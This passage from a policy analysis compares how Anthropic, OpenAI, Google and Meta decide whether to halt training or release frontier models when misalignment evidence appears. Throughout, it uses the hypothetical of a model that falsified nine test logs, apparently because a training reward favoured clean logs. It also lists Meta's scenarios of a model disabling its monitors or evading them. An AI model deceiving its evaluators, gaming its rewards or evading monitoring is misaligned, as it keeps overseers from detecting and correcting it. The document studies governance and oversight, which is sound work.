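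If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's strength in a dispute over misalignment would depend heavily on the staff. Employees might side with the founders, especially if a halt threatened the value of their shares. But the staff include the evaluators and safety researchers who understand the evidence best, and the founders might struggle to win their support against trustees acting on that evidence. The trust would be weaker if the danger were hard to explain, or if only a few people knew about it.

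Mowshowitz also thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. That mix suits a body that chooses directors, but judging whether nine falsified logs reveal a tendency to deceive requires more specialised knowledge. When the trustees lack that knowledge, they can request outside reviews.

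### From a promise to pause to conditional delays

For more than two years, the policy contained a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

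The company kept the promise but changed the related tests and standards. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also admitted some small lapses, including finishing an evaluation three days after the three-month deadline, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

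In May 2025, version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The same version stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, because, Anthropic argued, the relevant threats did not justify that protection. The change shows that the company could weaken its promise to stop when safeguards were inadequate by revising what counted as adequate.

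These earlier versions required Anthropic to address misalignment once a model crossed a capability threshold. When a model could do enough AI research by itself, the company had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report for the model so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

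Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Risk Reports and published safety roadmaps were new in this version. The company calls the roadmaps' targets public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The "strong argument" standard for misalignment is on the industry list.

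Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each developer's best course depends on what the others do. It argued that a lone pause could backfire because the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

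Whether the argument succeeds depends on the size of these indirect effects. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's model carries 3%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the pause removes its own 1%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from other companies' models by more than one percentage point in total, perhaps because they no longer have Anthropic's safety research to copy. The policy contains no estimate of this effect. The effect might also be much smaller for a two-month pause than for a two-year one, but the argument does not distinguish between them.

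Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, in April 2026, made explicit that the company could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic had, however, dropped its earlier obligation to pause regardless of competitors.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, when it has a clear lead and when all its close competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. The first promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

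Both promises depend on the threshold for automated AI research. The policy calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable". Models count as able to replace the research staff only if they cost no more than five times as much as the staff. AI progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as normal, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend is likely to accelerate further.

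To illustrate doubling, Anthropic supposes that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Fitting two such years of progress into one would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold,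 but agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

It is unclear whether the delay commitments apply to the finding. They concern highly capable models, whereas the finding was about the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. But the commitments also cover models that the company "will imminently develop", and its expectations about future models could satisfy that condition. The RSO would have to interpret the wording.

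Even if such a model exists, Anthropic may have no duty to delay. If a rival is six months behind and has poor protections, Anthropic lacks clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up, so the commitment for a company in the lead does not apply. It also lacks evidence that every competitor has strong protections, so it has no duty to match them. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision in this case, the one that worries it most, to the chief executive and the RSO. The board and the trustees join them if the argument for going ahead rests largely on the rival.

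### The criticism and Amodei's reply

If every company waits for its rivals to stop first, none of them will stop. Anthropic's conditional commitments partly address this by rewarding competitors who can show that they are being careful. The company hopes these commitments may help avoid an unintended "race to the bottom". But they work only if developers can observe each other's safety measures, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

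Mowshowitz's further objection concerns the company's incentives. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That plan gives the chief executive a strong commercial reason to accept an optimistic assessment of automated research. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, but still considers its safety culture inadequate.

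Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the strategy by arguing that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them, and that a leading company has the most influence of this kind. He accepts that leading also speeds up the field. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". He does favour slowing down, preferably through legislation that binds every frontier developer.

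Amodei's reply explains why Anthropic wants rules that also bind its competitors. It does less to answer the worry about incentives, because the promise to stop if confidence in safety is lost includes no test for when that has happened, and Amodei is one of the two people who would decide. He defends the company by citing his record of giving up revenue or part of a lead. That record is evidence that he will make some sacrifices, but it cannot show how he would respond to ambiguous evidence if he had much more to lose.

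On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would also decide when to resume.

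## OpenAI: one body advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises him. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions and can halt a release. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose agreement Anthropic's chief executive appears to need.

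Most of this decision chain comes from Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated on 15 April 2025. The company expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, noted that the framework was 17 months old and did not mention the company's new structure. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to Appendix B for details on deployment decisions.

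### What the Safety Advisory Group receives

The SAG works mainly from two kinds of report. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. For a model that has reached a capability threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can ask for a deeper investigation or an outside opinion. It then recommends deployment, requests more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.

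If the nine falsified logs had come from an OpenAI model, how they reached the SAG would depend partly on the model's capabilities. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The Safeguards Report might include the claim that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, and the nine runs would be direct evidence against that claim. But the report could also rely on other claims, such as that monitors catch harmful actions or that the model lacks the permissions to do much damage.

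A model below every threshold needs no Safeguards Report. The SAG might then learn of the nine runs only from a remark in the Capabilities Report about whether the test scores are reliable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI lists a separate misalignment report as a potential response when a model can act autonomously for long periods, but only if it also has High or Critical capability in one of the three categories.

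The SAG has the final word on some preliminary questions. It approves the descriptions of each threat that OpenAI tests for and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model. The framework can cover agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. By deciding that the framework covers such an agent, the SAG can ensure that somebody examines it before internal deployment.

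OpenAI says the SAG "will strive" to make its deployment recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. For example, if a monitor that detects log edits would be enough, the SAG should recommend the monitor instead of a delay.

### Advice the chief executive can reject

The chief executive or his delegate appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and he may reappoint them. The chair settles disagreements and makes any final decisions the group needs.

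Nothing in the framework prevents the chief executive from declining to reappoint a member who often recommends delays. Aghion and Tirole's point about self-censorship applies strongly here, because the person who can reject the group's advice also controls its membership. But choosing the advisers himself may also make him more receptive to their advice, because he is less likely to suspect that they are using nine falsified logs as a pretext to stop a launch.

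Outsiders cannot easily judge how independent the group is. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework, and it expects the chair to rotate.

The SAG also cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation. If the group asked for two more weeks to investigate the nine runs, Altman could, under the framework, release the model the next day and accept the remaining risk without his advisers' conclusion.

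OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If a recommendation is rejected, there should therefore be a record that other staff can find. However, the framework does not expressly require the chief executive to tell the SSC or the public when he rejects the group's advice. The committee can demand reports, but it may not think to ask unless it already knows there was a disagreement.

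The chief executive has similar control over the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and he decides through the standard process. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve changes to that company's policy. OpenAI presents material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for the purposes of EU law. That wording does not require either body's consent.

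Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's does not require a board vote on an argument that depends on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in some respects, since Anthropic does not promise to remain more protective than its competitors.

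### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG's advice depends on the people who run the tests and write the reports. Under the first version of the framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported regularly to the SAG.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

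Both accounts describe specialists who each take responsibility for one subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. The arrangement was not entirely new, because an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work. Yet OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026, and in May Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, described the group in court as one of several distinct safety groups, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. By August Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

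Moving evaluators closer to the engineers who build a model can improve the evidence. The engineers know how the training rewards work, so they might quickly discover that one reward favoured clean logs, and they can fix the problem sooner. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

The disadvantage is that an evaluator may report to a manager who also wants to ship the model, and the SAG may receive an accurate count of the nine runs with a reassuring explanation. OpenAI's arrangement limits this danger if the subject leaders answer only to Jain, because she is responsible for safety, but the danger grows if they also depend on product managers for staff, computing power or promotion.

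Dividing the work by subject creates a further difficulty for misalignment evidence, because a tendency to deceive can appear in any subject. Suppose the cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement specialists each find a few falsified logs in their own tests. Each finding is three times likelier if the model is dangerously misaligned than if it is not. Starting from the 0.2% probability in the earlier example, each specialist alone would raise it to about 0.6%. Someone who saw all three findings would multiply the odds by 27:

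(0.002 / 0.998) × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.054

The probability is then about 5%. The head of product's threshold is 2%, so the combined evidence would justify a halt even though none of the specialists alone would have reason to recommend one. This calculation assumes the findings are independent. If all three specialists used the same faulty test software, combining their results would add little.

Someone therefore has to compare findings across subjects before the reports reach the SAG, or the SAG has to notice the pattern itself. Jain is well placed to make that comparison, and OpenAI also has an alignment team. But misalignment is not one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed, and the *Preparedness Framework* does not assign anyone to combine such findings.

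The reports also depend on staff who are willing to raise doubts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, warned the SSC and the SAG that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, some evidence may never reach either body.

### How the oversight committee became separate from Altman

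OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its members included CEO Sam Altman, several other directors and five senior staff, so Altman could help review decisions that he or his subordinates had made. By September he had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure when asked by the newsletter Obsolete.

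The committee gained stronger legal powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). OpenAI had originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions.

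Under those conditions, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

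The conditions also require the company's directors, when deciding on safety and security, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose that, of the 20 units of loss that the head of product attributed to delay, 15 were lost profit and 5 were harm to patients waiting for the model. A director who followed the rule would count only the 5, so the threshold for a halt would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The 1% probability of dangerous misalignment would then justify a halt.

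A director could still argue that the lost profit would have paid for safety research and so served the mission. The rule applies to directors, including SSC members, but does not expressly cover an executive who approves a release. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so it is unclear how far the rule binds him when he makes the decisions Appendix B assigns to him.

### What the committee may halt

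Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC may require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It may do this even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

If the SSC learned of the nine falsified logs, it could therefore halt the release without first showing that the model had a High or Critical capability.

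Neither state's terms expressly let the SSC halt training or internal deployment. The phrase "up to and including" suggests halting a release is the strongest measure the drafters had in mind. The SSC could perhaps require lesser measures during training, such as more monitoring.

Another clause in the California memorandum may give the committee more authority. It describes the committee's oversight as covering "model development and deployment" and promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Development ordinarily includes training, so the committee could argue that a risky training run needs its approval. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum's discussion of halts mentions only releases. OpenAI has not published the contract between the Foundation and the company that contains the approval right.

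The contract would also determine whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

The *Preparedness Framework* gives the board another way to halt training or internal use. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and this power is not limited to releases. OpenAI wrote the passage before the Foundation and the company had separate boards, so it does not specify which board holds the power. The Foundation's board seems more likely, because the framework describes the SSC as one of the board's committees.

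Executives and staff can halt training much faster than a board can. OpenAI paused some training and internal work on Astra in August 2026, but it has not said who made that decision or whether the SSC took part.

### How the committee has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued in 2025 that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was illusory. He said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is some evidence to the contrary. He told the court that the SSC had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

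The delays that followed requests for information suggest that releases wait for the committee, at least sometimes. If so, the committee can slow a release by asking a question, without proving that the model is dangerous. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the SSC used its authority. The two requests might have concerned misalignment, biological weapons or something else. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption.

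Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel, and Kolter said it dealt with the whole range of safety and security issues, including chatbots' effects on mental health. All its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help oversee the company. Kolter's right to receive whatever the company's directors receive is valuable, but it does not help if nobody has told the directors about the nine logs either. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has strong formal authority but would have to work hard to learn enough to use it.

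The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's other main power, which is to remove the company's directors. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a company director. If the Foundation's board wanted to remove the company's directors for approving a dangerous release, most of its members would be voting to remove themselves. In July the Foundation had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain warned of possible conflicts of interest, because both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

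In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment therefore appears to meet a condition in the California memorandum, which required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board.

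Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The Foundation announced that he would recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal prevents him from using public office to judge a company he helps govern, but on the SSC he can still examine OpenAI's models and vote on whether to halt them.

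Christiano's expertise in alignment should make the committee harder to mislead. He can ask whether the evaluators repeated the nine runs under different rewards, and he can judge the answer. He also seems willing to disagree with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he is only one member of the committee, and he depends on OpenAI's staff to find the evidence and pass it on.

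### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board has used its most drastic power once. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove him, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned five days after the dismissal, after employees protested.

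No misalignment finding is known to have caused the dismissal. The directors publicly complained about the chief executive's lack of candour. The episode therefore can't show how the board would have responded to evidence like the nine falsified logs, but it does test whether the board could enforce a decision that the chief executive opposed.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and did so, but they could not make the company work without him. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* covers the testimony of Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted for the dismissal. She attributed Altman's return to the staff, who sided with him, and to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which worked to restore the status quo. Neither had a vote on the board, but they could have taken much of the company's value elsewhere. Three of the four directors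 who had dismissed Altman left the board when he returned. Six months later, he was a member of the new committee that oversaw safety.

The directors said their chief executive was not being candid with them, so they could not be confident that they would hear about decisions they might want to reverse. They could investigate, which is difficult for a board without staff, or replace him. They replaced him, and gave employees little specific evidence with which to judge the decision.

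Halting a release would disrupt the staff less than replacing the chief executive. They could keep their jobs and their leader, and might wait only a few weeks. The committee could also point to particular test results, which the company's safety researchers could check. As at Anthropic, the staff's support would probably depend on whether those researchers found the evidence alarming and on how much a halt threatened the value of employees' shares.

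The SSC also has legal support that the 2023 board lacked. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a state court in San Francisco can hear disputes over the memorandum. If Altman released a model that the committee had ordered OpenAI to hold back, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract with the company, but a court might take weeks to act. The Foundation could also replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him, but the staff would have to accept the dismissal, which they did not do in 2023.

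## Google, Meta and xAI: how far the decision-maker is named

Anthropic and OpenAI both identify the executives who decide whether a model goes ahead, but Google does so only in part. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before certain uses of a capable model, but Google does not name that function. Its other documents describe a forum that approves releases and several councils that mostly give advice. Meta names two roles in its framework, and xAI names none.

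### What needs approval at Google

Staff develop safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on what the model can access, and test whether a malicious user or the model itself could get around them. They then assess the remaining risk, and the governance function decides whether it is acceptable.

For misalignment, Google requires this review once a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, or either of two higher levels for accelerating or automating AI research. Google may not release such a model externally or put it to high-risk internal use until the governance function accepts the risk. Internal use is high-risk if it could enable a severe threat scenario. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

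In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google called its misalignment levels illustrative and set no rule for accepting the risk. It required a review of "large scale" internal use only for models that had reached the two research levels. The newer term, "high-risk", suits misalignment better than "large scale" because five engineers who let a model write the company's security software may create more danger than thousands who use it to summarise documents.

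Neither version extends the review to training. In version 3.1, reducing misalignment risk to an acceptable level is "required only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development".

Suppose the model that falsified nine logs belonged to Google and had reached the stealth level. Engineers would need approval to have it run experiments for the next Gemini model, because that would be automating research. The team training the suspect model could continue for another month without asking the governance function. Google's rule can therefore keep a suspect model from helping to build its successor, but it does not require anyone to decide whether to keep training the suspect model.

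Google sets one condition for further development, adequate security, but it would not fill this gap. Security measures make it harder for outsiders to steal or alter the model, and for the model to copy itself out of Google's systems, but they would not correct a scoring rule that rewards clean logs. Google does not assign the judgement about security to the governance function or to any other body. In December 2025 METR listed Google among the developers with conditions for halting development, but security was the only condition that applied to development in version 3.0, the version METR examined.

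Version 2.0 of the framework went further. In it, Google DeepMind (2025), the laboratory that builds the Gemini models, wrote that its response to a dangerous model might involve putting "deployment or further development on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. The passage did not oblige anyone to stop, but it gave the people reviewing the response a recognised occasion to consider halting training. Google dropped the passage in version 3.0 and did not restore it in 3.1.

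Google's managers can presumably still stop a training run under their ordinary authority, but they would have to take the initiative.

The timing of tests could also weaken the review of internal use. Google promises to fully assess a new model's capabilities before first deploying it externally. It may test earlier versions too, and it says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate". But the review of high-risk internal use applies only to models that have reached one of the levels. If engineers start using a model before anyone has tested it for stealth, they may not know they need approval.

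### The forum and councils behind the phrase

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is the closest thing to a named decision-maker. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), the forum "approves model releases". Google does not identify the forum's members or chair, or say whether one member's objection can block a launch.

The forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for releases, but Google doesn't say so in version 3.1. It is harder to tell who reviews high-risk internal use, because the February report discusses the forum only in connection with launches. Applications built on the models go through separate expert reviews, so someone who failed to stop a model at the forum might get another chance to object when a product team wanted to use it.

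The same report describes an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Its topics include technical safety and security, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. Google gives it no role in individual releases.

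A director on this council who heard about the nine falsified logs could still raise them with the full board, which has a board's usual authority over management. But the council's agenda is so broad and long-term that it seems unlikely to hear about nine runs of one test unless someone specifically reports them.

Google DeepMind also has, or had, two internal safety councils. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated web page, describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding review group. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, works with the first council on extreme risks from future systems. In April 2025 Google DeepMind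 (2025) described Legg's council as analysing those risks and "making recommendations on safety measures".

Two months earlier, in version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind had given these councils more than an advisory role. When a model came close enough to a critical level to trigger an alert, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. Its examples of such bodies were the two councils and a Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was carrying out the framework. But Google did not specify which council would approve which plan, or what would happen if they disagreed.

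It is unclear whether these councils still operate. Google stopped naming them in the framework in September 2025, and mentioned neither the Responsibility and Safety Council nor the AGI Safety Council in its February 2026 account of its governance forums. It may have kept both without listing them.

A reorganisation in 2026 adds to the uncertainty. *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind raising safety independence concerns*, a brief online news summary, reported that the team had moved to a corporate department focused on policy and that Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. If the summary is right, the team's move may have affected the Responsibility and Safety Council, because the head of responsibility co-chaired it.

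Some staff reportedly feared that the move would make safety evaluations less independent and separate researchers from the teams building the models. A reviewer outside the laboratory might be less likely to accept the developers' explanation of the nine logs, but might also hear about the logs later than one inside it would. The teams responsible for model behaviour, privacy and security reportedly stayed in DeepMind, so the people who find a problem may now answer to different managers from those who review it.

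| Body | Known members | Remit | Power | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not published | Model releases | Approves | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Advises | February 2026 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 | Undated web page |
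| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Extreme risks from AGI | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 | April 2025 and undated web page |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Not published | Response plans, under version 2.0 | Could approve response plans | February 2025 |

### Is ordinary escalation enough?

Google describes its governance in one short paragraph of version 3.1. The company says it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks "across all levels of the organization", and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures".

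*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which gives a GovAI researcher's own view and not GovAI's, welcomes the update overall but objects that the governance section leaves unclear which person or team makes each decision, how concerns are escalated, who can stop a deployment, and how the company settles disputes between its teams. Google does not appear to have replied publicly. The researcher treats the governance section as an addition. It is new compared with version 3.0, but version 2.0 also had one, which included names that Google has now left out.

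There is a reasonable case for Google's approach. A company its size already has lawyers, compliance officers and managers whose job is to pass serious problems upward, and its staff can find out internally whom to contact. Names in a public document soon go out of date, as the uncertainty over the councils illustrates. A general term also lets Google send questions about biological weapons and questions about deception to different experts.

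Having several kinds of review can also make up for a long chain of command. Suppose a concern about the nine logs must pass through four managers before it reaches someone who can stop the release, and each manager passes it on 80% of the time. It reaches the top in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). But if the legal, compliance and safety staff each have a separate route of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

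1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

That is about as good as a single step to a named council, at 80%.

The calculation assumes that the three routes fail independently, but here they probably would not. All three reviews would start from the evaluators' account of the nine runs. If the evaluators attributed the runs to a software fault, the lawyers and compliance officers would have nothing to escalate.

Employees also need an occasion to escalate concerns. A launch has a date and a review, so a worried employee knows when to object and roughly to whom, but nothing similar happens when a training run enters its sixth week. And top executives at a large company have many other products to supervise, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning they will tend to defer to their subordinates.

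Ordinary escalation may well be enough for a release decision if the evaluators agree that the finding is serious. It seems less adequate for ambiguous findings and for decisions about training. It also gives outsiders no way to check a decision afterwards. Google has legal duties to allocate responsibility internally, but unless it publishes who must approve a release, outsiders cannot tell whether the right person approved it.

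### Meta: two posts, one above the other

Meta is more specific about who decides. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* assigns the decisions to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. An earlier version referred only to "senior decision-makers". The current version dates from 8 April 2026, when Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as significantly more rigorous.

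The two officials first rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical, usually based on tests without safeguards. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. After staff assess the remaining risk, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards, or approve deployment.

That wording suggests that either official could approve a model alone, but elsewhere in the framework Meta requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Director also works under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. The Director could not approve a release that the Chief AI Officer opposed, but the Chief AI Officer could apparently approve one that the Director wanted to delay because of the nine falsified logs.

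The Director may have more influence over the initial rating, which Meta has both officials decide. If the Director insisted on a high rating, the model could be released only with effective safeguards. But Meta has no published rule for disagreements about the rating, and the Director would be disagreeing with a superior. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap for disagreements between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, although it requires a determination from both before work proceeds.

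Meta's framework now covers misalignment more directly because it includes loss of control, whereas METR's 2025 comparison listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. The new version's scenarios include a model that disables or corrupts the systems monitoring it, one that changes its behaviour to evade them, and one whose behaviour in tests does not predict its behaviour in use. A model that edits a log to hide a failure comes close to the first scenario. Meta would still have to judge whether the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, so a weak model that falsified logs might receive the lowest rating.

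Two other Meta provisions could help such a finding reach the right people. Meta withholds some of its tests of models' tendencies from the teams that train the models, which makes it harder to tune a model to pass. It also promises to highlight undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming, in its published reports on released models. Outsiders could then learn about the nine runs, though perhaps not until the model was released.

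Unlike Google, Meta applies its rules for loss of control to training. It rates a model critical if continued development could itself contribute substantially to one of the catastrophic scenarios. Meta will then continue development only after completing its risk assessments and showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The earlier version, which METR quoted, said more bluntly that Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The new version still bars Meta from continuing without proven safeguards, which in practice halts development until they exist, but its heading for critical models, "Develop with Mitigations", sounds more permissive. It also covers more cases, because the old threshold applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta does not state who must authorise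 further development, although the two officials who assign the rating are the obvious candidates.

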